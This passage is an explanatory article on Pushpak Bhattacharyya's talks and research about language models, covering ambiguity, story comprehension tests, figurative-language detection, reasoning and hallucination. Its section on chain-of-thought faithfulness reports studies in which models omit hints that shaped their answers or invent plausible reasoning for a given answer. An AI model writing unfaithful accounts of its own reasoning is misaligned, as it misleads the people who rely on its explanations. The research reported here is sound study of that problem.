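# Pushpak Bhattacharyya's public talks on the limits of large language models

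## Bhattacharyya, his view of language, and the record of his talks

Pushpak Bhattacharyya (1962–2025) was an Indian computer scientist who worked on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that gets computers to analyse and produce human language. He taught at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay for 37 years. In his last few years there, he lectured and gave interviews about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers then usually tune them to follow instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models famous. Bhattacharyya already had a settled view of what makes language hard for a machine, and he had worked throughout his career on Indian languages, many of which have millions of speakers but little digital text.

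Bhattacharyya joined IIT Bombay in 1988. His former doctoral student Kunchukuttan (2025), in the memorial lecture *Prof. Pushpak Bhattacharya*, calls the institute's Centre for Indian Language Technology his life's work. Linguists and engineers shared the laboratory, and students had to leave documented code and data when they left. Kunchukuttan later found neglected collections of translated text in that archive and used them to help build translation systems for 100 language pairs. Bhattacharyya also directed IIT Patna from 2015 to 2020 or 2021 (accounts differ). In 2016 he was the first India-based president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. ACL's *In Memory of Professor Pushpak Bhattacharyya* credits him with laying foundations for the discipline in India, especially in machine translation and in the computational study of meaning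 for languages with few resources. The *Obituary* from the Indian National Academy of Engineering (INAE) credits him with more than 350 papers and describes his work on automatic sarcasm detection as pioneering. He died on 5 October 2025.

Of Bhattacharyya's projects, IndoWordNet, a dictionary of word meanings for about 20 Indian languages, best shows how he thought about language. A wordnet sorts words into synsets, sets of words that share one meaning, and links the synsets by relations such as "is a kind of". The English word "bank" would appear in one synset with words for a lender and in another with words for the side of a river. Kunchukuttan puts IndoWordNet at 25,000 to 30,000 synsets. To avoid starting from nothing in each language, Bhattacharyya pioneered what he called the expansion approach, in which lexicographers take the synsets of an existing wordnet, supply the new language's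 words for each meaning, and keep the relations. Distinctions found only in the new language are missing until someone adds them by hand, but the synsets line up across languages, so researchers can use what they learn about word senses in one language to guess at senses in another.

Kunchukuttan traces the project to the beliefs that ambiguity is central to NLP and that good machine learning needs text carefully annotated by experts. The second belief is harder to defend now that LLMs learn mostly from raw text, without sense labels.

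### How a large language model works

In August 2023 Bhattacharyya lectured on these models at INS Valsura, the Indian Navy's electrical training establishment. He began with next-word probabilities and the fragment "pizza with loads of". An English speaker expects "cheese", might accept "olives", and does not expect "gravel". A language model turns that expectation into numbers. It might give "cheese" a probability of 0.4, "olives" 0.05 and "gravel" almost nothing (the figures here are invented), with the probabilities of all the words in its vocabulary adding up to 1. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

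P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. To write, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In practice the units are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of them.

Older language models calculated probabilities by counting. A model that uses the last two words to predict the next one divides the number of times "loads of cheese" occurs in its training text by the number of times "loads of" occurs. This fails for the pizza fragment because the most important word, "pizza", is outside the two-word window, and after "loads of" alone, "money" is as good a guess as "cheese". Widening the window does not help much, because most long strings of words occur once or never in the training text, leaving little or nothing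 to count.

The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, avoids this problem and is the next topic in the lecture. It represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates each vector with information from the others through an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, scales the results and converts them into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. In the pizza example, a large weight on "pizza" brings information about food into the vector at "of", however many words lie between them. The network has dozens of such layers, and the last one produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, which is converted into the probability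 of that token coming next. Attention also gives "bank" different vectors near "loan" and near "river", without using synsets.

In the 2023 account, training had three stages. In pretraining, the network reads text and receives a penalty for each token equal to −log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If "cheese" comes next and the model gave it a probability of 0.4, the penalty is about 0.9; at 0.01 it would be 4.6. An algorithm adjusts billions of weights, a little at a time, to lower the average penalty. The text needs no labels. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question.

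Supervised fine-tuning comes second. People write instructions together with good answers, and the network trains on these in much the same way as before. The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r, set up so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

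1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means a probability of about 88%. Further training pushes the LLM towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty if it drifts too far from the fine-tuned version. *Indian Language Computing* (2023), the abstract of another talk from the same year, presents instruction tuning and reinforcement learning as ways of aligning models with human intention. The training aligns the LLM with what annotators liked, which matches what is true only as far as the annotators could tell. Developers have since made today's reasoning models, LLMs that write out intermediate steps before a final answer, by adding heavy reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

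### Two pillars and one difficulty

Bhattacharyya called linguistics and probability the "two pillars" of NLP, and ambiguity its main challenge. A word or sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one possible meaning. Linguistics describes the possible meanings, and probability ranks them.

Bhattacharyya liked to use newspaper headlines as examples because they leave out the small words that normally show which meaning is intended. A common example in NLP teaching is "Teacher strikes idle kids". If "strikes" is a noun, "idle" is the verb, and the headline means that walkouts by teachers leave children with nothing to do. It could also mean that a teacher is hitting lazy children, with "strikes" as the verb and "idle" as an adjective. Both readings are grammatical, so readers choose between them using what they know about the world and about newspapers. They prefer the first because labour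 disputes make the news more often, and because a newspaper would hardly report an assault in those words.

In his Hindi example, an even smaller change alters the meaning. A sentence says that an office "was kept closed", *band rakha gaya* (बंद रखा गया). Moving one consonant across the gap between the first two words gives *bandar kha gaya* (बंदर खा गया), "the monkey ate it", with the same letters in the same order. Because Hindi allows the object to come before the subject, the whole sentence now says that a monkey ate the office. A typing slip can produce the wrong version, and in speech there is no written gap to tell the two apart.

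Probability can resolve this ambiguity. Given a sound S, a speech recogniser looks for the word sequence W that maximises P(S | W) × P(W). The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and it is nearly equal for the two readings. The choice therefore depends on P(W), the probability of the word sequence in Hindi, which is much higher for the reading in which the office closes than for the one in which monkeys eat it. Language models compute P(W), so next-word prediction was used to resolve ambiguity long before it was used in chatbots.

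Bhattacharyya had taught this material for years. Class Central's *Natural Language Processing* lists his recorded course for NPTEL, India's public programme of online university teaching. The syllabus includes word boundary detection, "argmax" computations (finding the most probable candidate) and the diversity of word forms in Indian languages. So he was already familiar with the probability half of an LLM. The models cast doubt on the other pillar, since a transformer resolves many ambiguities without a grammar or dictionary written for it.

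Some of the ambiguity he worked on arises across sentences. Hasgeek's conference page *Anthill Inside 2018* (2018) has the abstract of a talk in which he planned to cover sarcasm and "thwarting". A thwarted review might praise a film's cast, music and camerawork, then call the film a failure. Because most of its sentences are positive, a program that adds up the sentiment of the words wrongly classifies the review as positive.

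### Before and after ChatGPT

That abstract, from July 2018, is his only firmly dated statement from before ChatGPT that comes close to the question of machine understanding. He opens it by asking whether computers can think or have emotions, and calls these real possibilities on the horizon. He does not mention language models, but the omission means little, because OpenAI had published the first GPT model only the month before and the talk was about emotion. The abstract is also rather weak evidence of his outlook, since conference abstracts are partly advertisements. Still, its opening suggests that he did not think the question absurd.

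Two interviews are undated. The one with INDIAai, the Indian government's AI portal, describes him as the former director of IIT Patna, so it almost certainly dates from 2020 or later. He doesn't mention language models in it, but he complains that machine learning tools let people solve a problem without understanding what makes it hard. He advises students who want to automate legal work to read the judgments themselves, even if that means reading 150 documents. This is advice about how students should work rather than an early warning about LLMs. He also recommends the same two foundations as he does elsewhere, probability and, for NLP, linguistics.

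The interview with Analytics India Magazine probably dates from late 2023 or 2024, after ChatGPT's release, because it describes as recent a paper on predicting intent and emotion that came out in a journal around the turn of 2024. In it Bhattacharyya calls himself "one of the few NLP researchers who give equal importance to linguistics and computation". He proposes that developers of models for Indian languages choose one language, one task and one domain, such as answering farming questions in Konkani or judging the sentiment of railway-booking messages in Manipuri, and connect the small models into a larger one afterwards. LLM developers mostly train one network on everything instead. He does not say in the interview whether either sort of model understands anything. He says he was drawn to AI as an undergraduate by his astonishment that a lifeless circuit board for adding two numbers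 could make decisions.

No known interview with him can be firmly dated to before November 2022, so there is no basis for saying whether ChatGPT changed his mind.

### The talks and interviews

The surviving record is uneven, and the form in which an item survives limits what it can establish:

- **July 2018:** talk on sentiment and emotion at Anthill Inside. Abstract.
- **August 2023:** lecture on LLMs at INS Valsura. Slides.
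- **Late 2023 or 2024, by inference:** interview with Analytics India Magazine. Quotation and paraphrase.
- **2024:** tutorial that bears on hallucination, the production of fluent but false or unsupported text.
- **October 2024, by inference:** television interview on AI and translation. Recording.
- **December 2024:** keynote that bears on Indian languages with little data.
- **2025:** interview on language models. Quotation.
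- **2025:** keynote at the ICETACS conference. Speaker listing only.
- **Undated, 2020 or later:** interview with INDIAai. Quotation.
- **Undated:** NPTEL lecture course. Recording.
- **Undated:** guest lecture at NIT Trichy, an engineering institute. Organisers' announcement.

Recordings are the best evidence of Bhattacharyya's own words. Direct quotations in interviews come next, though an editor chose which to keep. Paraphrase is weaker, and we know the farming and railway proposal partly through paraphrase. Slides are good evidence of which topics and examples he chose, but they leave out what he said aloud, and a lecturer may show a sentence in order to criticize it. An abstract records only what he planned to say.

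Sansad TV, the Indian parliament's channel, introduces its television interview with Bhattacharyya by claiming that AI can bridge language gaps and revolutionise global communication. That is the channel's description, and he may not have put it so strongly. The interview appears to date from 6 October 2024, based on its subject, because *AI Explained* (2024), Sansad TV's episode list for a series, gives that date for a programme on breaking language barriers.

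NIT Trichy's *Dr.Pushpak Bhattacharyya* is more likely to mislead readers about his views. The announcement opens with a quotation from Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, to the effect that very complex problems force AI to move away from pure logic, and the organisers promise that Bhattacharyya will prove it. ICETACS 2025's *Keynote* names him as a speaker but gives no title for his talk. CERN's *Bhattacharyya, Pushpak*, on the website of its Sparks! forum, has only a biography.

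Joint work needs to be considered separately from Bhattacharyya's own talks. His speaker page on Underline, a site that hosts conference recordings, lists 12 presentations, with subject tags that include reasoning, knowledge graphs and prompting. Such talks usually present papers with several authors, and a student often gives them. The Reserve Bank of India's 2025 report on AI in finance came from a committee he chaired, so its recommendations should be attributed to the committee.

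## Understanding and reasoning in language models

When people ask whether a language model "understands", they may mean any of three abilities: producing apt language, grasping what a text means, or drawing valid conclusions from it. A model can have one of these without the others. It may write a good summary of a story it has misread, or read every clause of a contract correctly and then draw an invalid conclusion. Few people in 2023 doubted that ChatGPT could produce apt language. Bhattacharyya's material from that year is mostly about grasping meaning, and an interview he gave in 2025 is mostly about reasoning.

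### The shipwreck test

Bhattacharyya's slides from August 2023 include a test in which he asked ChatGPT whether a story was right. In the story, a ship is wrecked and everyone on board dies, yet the captain survives, boils potatoes on a beach and discovers glass.

The plot resembles a legend that Pliny the Elder recorded in the first century. Merchants landed on a beach, found no stones to hold up their cooking pots, used blocks of soda from their cargo instead, and saw glass run out of the fire. Soda does help make glass, because it lowers the temperature at which sand melts, but the potatoes the captain is cooking contribute nothing to it.

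ChatGPT's reply makes one good objection, that glass is far older than the story implies. People made glass more than 4,000 years ago, and no European sailor could have boiled a potato before the sixteenth century. But the reply misreads the story as one in which the captain makes glass from potatoes. It also leaves out the most obvious fault, that the captain is alive after everyone on the ship has died.

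*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) provides terms for these faults. The date of glass is a factual error because it conflicts with the real world. The captain's survival is a continuity error because the rest of the story implies that it is false. "All on board died" implies that the captain died, provided the reader adds the unstated premise that captains are on board their ships. ChatGPT caught the factual error, which requires knowledge of history, but missed the continuity error, even though finding it takes only attention to the text.

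A more charitable explanation is that the model read "all on board died" as "everyone else died". Many human readers would do the same, because people correct small slips as they read. "Right" is also ambiguous, and a model that took it to mean "historically accurate" would have no particular reason to check who survived.

One reply can't settle which explanation is correct. It shows that some version of ChatGPT, in or before August 2023, could misread a short story while writing fluently about it. How often this happened is unknown, because ChatGPT picks its words partly at random and might have answered differently on a second attempt. The slides don't name the version, and OpenAI was offering both GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-4 at the time. The slides also don't include Bhattacharyya's own verdict, and their comparison of chatbots is quoted from The Verge, a technology news site.

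Ahuja and colleagues ran a far larger test of the same skill. They took a fact from the opening of an old tale, had an LLM rewrite the tale as if that fact were false, and then joined the original opening to the rewritten remainder. Human checkers kept only the stories that contradicted themselves. The test used 207 flawed stories and 207 sound ones, so guessing would score 50%. Nine undergraduate English majors, working on a sample, were right 76% of the time, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did equally well. On stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model scored only 61%, and most models scored close to chance. One of the models' mistakes was losing track of which characters were still alive, much like what happened with the captain. People made mistakes too, but mostly by overlooking details. These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about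 the models of late 2026.

### Saying one thing and meaning another

Bhattacharyya's 2023 lecture material also has a wish list for conversational AI: emotion, sarcasm, humour, metaphor and irony. In most of these, the literal sense of the words is a poor guide to what the speaker means. A customer who writes "lovely, another delay" is complaining, but a program that reads only the literal sense will take the message as praise. Emotion belongs on the list because it is often the clue to the intended meaning, as people are rarely pleased by a delay. The list shows which abilities he thought were worth having, but it is weak evidence about what models could do in 2023.

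His group was working on part of the list. In *A Match Made in Heaven* (2023), Badathala, Kalarani, Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained programs to detect hyperbole (deliberate exaggeration) and metaphor (implicit comparison). The group thought the two overlap so much that a program should learn them together, whereas earlier researchers had treated them as separate tasks. The group labeled "They cooked a turkey the size of a cow" as both. In HYPO, one of the data sets, 515 of the 709 hyperbolic sentences were also metaphorical.

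To test the idea, the group needed sentences labelled for both hyperbole and metaphor, but no such collection existed. Four annotators added metaphor labels to two hyperbole data sets, HYPO and HYPO-L, and hyperbole labels to two metaphor data sets, LCC and TroFi, for about 16,000 sentences in all. The annotators agreed only partly on a trial sample, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The group then compared versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa trained on one task with versions trained on both. These transformers are much smaller than the one behind ChatGPT.

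The measure was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged sentences that really are hyperbolic) and recall R (the share of hyperbolic sentences that the program flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Joint training raised the best hyperbole score on HYPO from 0.864 to 0.881, compared with 0.781 for the best earlier system. It also raised the metaphor score from 0.794 to 0.805 on LCC and from 0.490 to 0.573 on TroFi. The gains were usually small, and the harder data sets remained difficult. The trained program missed "What kind of sorcery is this?" altogether and marked "You're grumpy" as a metaphor.

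In an appendix, Badathala and colleagues describe an informal trial of LLMs. They judged that the open models LLaMA and BLOOM had no deeper understanding of metaphor or hyperbole. ChatGPT could define both and classify well-known examples, but it struggled when a sentence contained both at once. It called "That sharp bend is a death-trap for motorists" a metaphor and denied that it was hyperbole. When the researchers asked whether "death-trap" wasn't a hyperbole, it agreed that it was. They describe this as the model correcting itself, but it could just as well have been agreeing with a leading question. They don't report challenging any of its correct answers in the same way.

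Two years later Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hyperbole and Metaphor Detection with Their Bidirectional Dynamic Interaction and Emotion Knowledge*, returned to the same four data sets. They compared the best 2023 program with an LLM that received only instructions, and they tried several kinds of instruction. A plain prompt asked for the labels. A step-by-step prompt asked the model to reason first. Their own method had the model analyse the emotion in the sentence, work out what it was comparing with what, use its finding on one figure of speech to help decide on the other, and check the result. The F1 scores were:

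| Data set and task | Trained program, 2023 | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Emotion-first method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO, hyperbole | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.832 | 0.908 |
| HYPO, metaphor | 0.787 | 0.714 | 0.772 | 0.845 |
| HYPO-L, hyperbole | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.728 | 0.793 |
| HYPO-L, metaphor | 0.572 | 0.671 | 0.726 | 0.803 |
| LCC, hyperbole | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.775 | 0.849 |
| LCC, metaphor | 0.805 | 0.752 | 0.836 | 0.913 |
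| TroFi, hyperbole | 0.561 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.842 |
| TroFi, metaphor | 0.573 | 0.669 | 0.707 | 0.766 |

When told only to go step by step, the LLM beat the specialised program on every data set except HYPO. The 2023 scores are therefore out of date, but the thinking behind them holds up better, because the winning method kept the link between hyperbole and metaphor and put emotion first. Some of its advantage may come from querying the model several times per sentence.

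### Reasoning as the next turn

Bhattacharyya's fullest dated remarks on reasoning are in *Teaching AI to reason*, a March 2025 article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra. He says that AI changes its paradigm about every 20 years and is due for another change. Early AI searched for solutions using an explicit description of a problem. In the 2000s, the large amount of data from the internet made machine learning dominant. He says the next change is to reasoning, and describes it as a pendulum swinging back.

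The 20-year rhythm fits the history only roughly. NLP researchers began moving to statistics around 1990, and neural networks became dominant in the 2010s. The image of a pendulum fits better, though not perfectly, because the developers of today's reasoning models have not gone back to hand-written rules.

Bhattacharyya gives two reasons for wanting visible steps, efficiency and trust. Intermediate results make a system more efficient because it can drop an unpromising line of reasoning before reaching an answer, as search did in early AI. Language models may not do this. In the plot-hole test, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its output from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000, but its score for locating the error fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Reasoning models often made a wrong guess and stuck with it.

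Bhattacharyya thinks people find it easier to trust an AI that explains step by step how it reached an answer, just as they do with other people. He adds that AI without causal reasoning will be of little use in health, law and finance, because people want explanations for decisions that affect their health or their money.

"Causal reasoning" has two meanings here. It can mean reasoning about causes in the world, such as whether a drug lowered a patient's blood pressure, or giving a true account of what caused the system's own decision, such as why it refused a loan. A system could be good at one and very bad at the other. Work on the first was already under way. In the same article, Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research India describes training language models on small invented causal systems with up to six linked items and finding that they could then follow chains of eight, though this does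 not help explain a system's own decisions.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, rejects the analogy with people. He tells Shaastra that the intermediate tokens need not look like thoughts. People trust them because they use phrases that we associate with thinking, and he regards this as a human flaw that developers should not exploit. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) go further and call it dangerous to treat such text as showing how a model works. Kambhampati proposes using an outside program to test the model's answer and return it with a reason if it is wrong, so that people can trust the check without having to believe the explanation.

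Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras says in the article that people often decide first and find a rationale afterwards, so the question is whether we want to hold AI to a higher standard.

### Do the written steps reflect the computation?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In a common test, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the cue evidently influenced it. The researchers then count how often the written steps include the cue as a reason for the answer.

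Reasoning models do better on this test than their predecessors, but still not well. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in another team's test, with six types of hint, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints only 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. The rate depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* also describes a third experiment, on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints about 95% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

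However, a model's written steps may be incomplete rather than false when they leave out a hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that this may happen because the model had limited space for writing the steps. Similarly, a doctor's note that omits one influence on a diagnosis may be accurate in everything it includes, but it would still be a poor explanation for the patient if that influence decided the diagnosis.

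Other researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't rely on the steps. The overview *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that written steps influence the answer more when a problem requires heavy computation and when developers have trained the model to reason, while larger models without that training tend to ignore the steps they write. It also describes Anthropic's study of the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model sometimes invented plausible reasoning to support an answer supplied in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes models that keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer.

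*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) takes a newer approach, comparing a model's written reasoning with its internal states as both develop. The two followed more similar paths when the reasoning was faithful, particularly towards the end. A hospital might eventually use a method like this to identify which explanations to distrust, which it cannot do by reading the explanations alone.

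Bhattacharyya's group has also produced evidence on this question. *PUB* (2024) is a benchmark of 14 tasks on implied and context-dependent meaning. *Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, June 2025), a joint paper, is about indirect answers. For example, someone who replies "Can birds fly?" to the question "Can you make a cake?" means yes. The researchers trained small models either on the correct labels alone or on labels preceded by a written "thought" that explained them. Adding thoughts raised the best model's F1 from 0.82 to 0.93, level with a model about 35 times its size without this training. Training on wrong thoughts lowered F1 to as little as 0.02, so the content of the thoughts clearly mattered.

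But GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct thoughts after seeing the right answers, so the small models learned from justifications worked out backwards. Ravindran says people do much the same when they justify their own answers. Also, 29% of the best model's wrong answers followed a correct thought. In one example, a speaker who is asked about big plans for the weekend replies, "I have a number of things to do". The model wrote that this person probably had significant commitments, but then answered no. Sravanthi and colleagues caution in a footnote that "thoughts" here do not imply human cognition. That is close to Kambhampati's position, but the paper has five authors, so the view can't be credited to Bhattacharyya alone.

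His claim about trust therefore holds only in part. An expert can check whether a written argument is valid without knowing how the network produced it, and a doctor may well catch a mistake that way. But a person who wants to know why a system refused them a loan needs a faithful account of its decision, and readable steps don't guarantee one.

### Proofs and open-ended work

Recent results in mathematics count against the charge that LLMs cannot really reason. In March 2025 Kambhampati compared the models to students from India's coaching centres, who may have seen a similar question before. An open problem, however, has no published answer to memorise. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space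 into itself. The answer is no, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* A week earlier OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, which Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

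A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether or not the steps match what happened inside the neural network that produced it. A network whose proofs pass is therefore drawing valid conclusions, the ability that critics said was missing. Proof checkers come from the older, rule-based side of computing, which gives some support to Bhattacharyya's pendulum, since a neural network finds the argument and a program built on logic certifies it.

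Much of what Bhattacharyya cared about has no such checker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which frontier agents wrote AI research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. They call these first results and plan to repeat the test with better models. Interpreting sarcasm or implied meaning is a much smaller task than writing a research paper, but it is also hard to verify. The right reading depends on context, culture and the people involved, so developers can't simply reward a model whenever a program confirms its answer. The proofs are therefore little evidence of whether a model would now notice that the captain is dead.

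### 2023 and 2025 compared

Bhattacharyya's dated statements do not show that he changed his mind. His 2023 slides contain a test but give no verdict that he could later have abandoned. In 2025 he praised what visible steps make possible, but Shaastra does not quote him as saying that reasoning models understand what they read.

The models had changed. ChatGPT had no special training for reasoning in August 2023, but by March 2025 OpenAI had released o1 and DeepSeek had released R1. Most of the difference between the two records, however, comes from the change of subject. Bhattacharyya chose the shipwreck story for his own lecture, while Shaastra's article was about reasoning from the start, and his remarks address that theme. He apparently remained interested in implied meaning, since the joint paper on indirect answers appeared three months after the interview and lists sarcasm among the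 things its best model still got wrong.

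## Hallucination, grounding and trust

LLMs invent facts, and valid reasoning from an invented premise can still lead to a false conclusion. Researchers call this invention hallucination, which means fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Grounding connects a model's output to something outside it, such as a document, a database or a patient's scan. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

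Other faults can look like hallucination to a reader. Suppose a radiologist dictates that a patient has a pancreatic cyst measuring 1.4 by 3 by 2.2 cm, and a program writes the report. If the report mentions a gallstone that nobody saw, the program has hallucinated. If it omits the cyst, that is an ordinary error, since nothing was invented. If it multiplies the three lengths and gives the volume as 9.24 cc, it has reasoned badly from correct facts, because a cyst is closer to an ellipsoid than to a box and the volume is about 4.8 cc. A calculator would fix that error, but it would not remove the invented gallstone. Bias would show up only across many reports, for example if the program suggested anxiety more often for women than for men with the same scans.

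### Why models state falsehoods, and how often

In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attributed hallucination to both pretraining and testing. In pretraining, a network can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a stranger's name doesn't reveal their birthday. If the training text mentions the date only once, the network has little to learn it from, yet it must still assign probabilities to possible dates. Kalai's group proved, under certain assumptions, that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, a model will get roughly a fifth or more of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining. Word-counting models had similar trouble with rare strings.

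Testing then rewards the guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing always pays. Kalai's group proposed stating a confidence level t in the instructions and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing becomes

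p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right does better to abstain.

OpenAI's figures from the same month show how much abstaining matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its earlier models tended to get wrong, o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong on 75% of the set. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and was wrong on 26%. o4-mini also got slightly more questions right (24% against 22%), so a ranking by accuracy alone would have put it first. Both were small models facing deliberately hard questions, so these rates don't show how often models are wrong in everyday use, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

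### Bias as a kind of hallucination

In May 2024 Bhattacharyya and five colleagues presented a half-day tutorial at LREC-COLING, a conference on computational linguistics. *Addressing Bias and Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Sahoo, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), the text of the tutorial, is joint work by all six, four of them his students, and doesn't show which ideas were his. The outline allots 120 of the 180 minutes to defining, measuring and reducing bias, and 20 to hallucination, including 10 on the link between the two.

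Sahoo and colleagues propose that bias can be seen as a hallucination problem. Their brief argument is that hallucinated text often contains biases, that hallucination helps to spread biased content, and that the two have similar causes. In an invented example, a model reads "The nurse spoke to the surgeon" and writes in its summary that she spoke to him. The source gives neither person's sex. The model has filled the gap with whatever was most common in its training text, so the summary is both unsupported and stereotyped.

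But a true statement can still be biased. Suppose a model summarises the careers of two job candidates who each spent two years out of work, and mentions the gap only for the woman. The source supports every sentence, so a check for hallucination would pass the summary. A model can also hallucinate without bias, for example by giving the wrong date for a treaty. Some of the bias measures in the tutorial apply to word vectors, which are neither true nor false. One of them, WEAT, can test whether the vectors for men's names lie closer to those for career words than the vectors for women's names do. The proposal fits cases where a model fills in missing information with a stereotype, but a developer who treated all bias this way would miss bias in which true facts a model includes.

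### Detecting hallucinations from eye movements

The tutorial's detection method uses human eye movements and comes from an earlier study by the group. In *Eyes Show the Way*, Maharaj, Saxena and colleagues (2023) objected that many detectors check claims against an encyclopedia or knowledge graph, which someone has to keep up to date. They hoped that a record of where people look while checking a claim could replace some of that knowledge.

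Five readers aged 21 to 25 each judged 500 claims against short passages, which averaged 92 words, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The claims and passages came from FactCC, a data set whose makers produced false claims by altering sentences from the passages, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation. The readers typically memorised the claim, skimmed the passage for a similarly worded sentence, and read that sentence closely. On average, they gave one or two sentences 78% of their attention.

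The detector imitates this in four steps:

1. Five language models score how similar each sentence in the passage is to the claim. They vote, and the program keeps only the winning sentence.
2. A network trained on eye-movement recordings estimates how long a reader would look at each token in the claim and the chosen sentence. This gives every token a weight.
3. BERT converts the same tokens into vectors that reflect their context.
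4. The program multiplies each vector by its weight, and a final layer turns the result into a probability that the claim is a hallucination.

Once trained, the detector works without an eye tracker. In one example, a passage describes how mourners remembered a man named Sean Collier, and the altered claim replaces his name with "she". The detector gave "she" a high weight and flagged the claim.

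The test set contained 441 sound claims and only 62 altered ones, so a program that approved everything would have been right 88% of the time. Maharaj and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on sound and altered claims, which would give such a program 50%. Their detector scored 69.5% by choosing the relevant sentence, 86.4% with token weights added, and 87.1% with those weights trained on gaze recordings. ChatGPT scored 79.5% at best, and the strongest specialised rival, SummaC-Conv, reached 89.5%. These scores are now dated, but the comparison with and without gaze recordings still matters. Watching readers suggested a good design, but training on the recordings themselves added only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

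The study also did not test the hope behind it, that a detector could work without outside knowledge, because every claim came with a passage to check it against. Given only the claim that Pluto is a planet, the detector would have no sentence to compare it with. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only artificial alterations and left out sarcasm and thwarting, both of which Bhattacharyya had planned to discuss in his 2018 talk.

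### From dictation to radiology report

Bhattacharyya's group also tried to ground text while a program was generating it. Radiologists often dictate brief notes, which a typist expands by editing a template that describes a healthy patient. The radiologist then corrects and signs the report. In *Knowledge Graph Construction and Its Application in Automatic Radiology Report Generation*, Kale, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022) automated the typist's work. Their system filled in details missing from the dictation using a knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities and labelled relations between them, such as (right lobe, PartOf, liver).

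Radiologists outlined a graph for each organ, and a program filled it in from about 100,000 anonymised reports. The extraction depended heavily on prepositions. In "normal in size", the word "in" introduces a property, while in "lesion in right lobe" it introduces a place. The program labelled the sense of each preposition and converted it into a relation. This step belongs to the linguistic pillar of Bhattacharyya's NLP. The program extracted facts with an F1 of 0.92. A general-purpose tool, OpenIE, scored 0.58, even though the group graded it only on finding the right pairs of entities, not on the relations between them.

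In the paper's main example, the radiologist dictates "Acute pancreatitis" and then describes a thick-walled cyst in the head of the pancreas, with the measurements given earlier. The program extracts the disease, the cyst, its size and its location. It looks up acute pancreatitis in the graph and finds the usual signs: an enlarged pancreas, an uneven texture on ultrasound, and fluid around the organ. It puts these into a ready-made sentence for inflammations. It then finds the most similar dictation in a stored collection and uses it to identify which sentences of the healthy template to replace. The description of the pancreatitis replaces "Pancreas is normal in size and echotexture", and the description of the cyst replaces the sentence denying any lesion. The other organs keep their normal descriptions.

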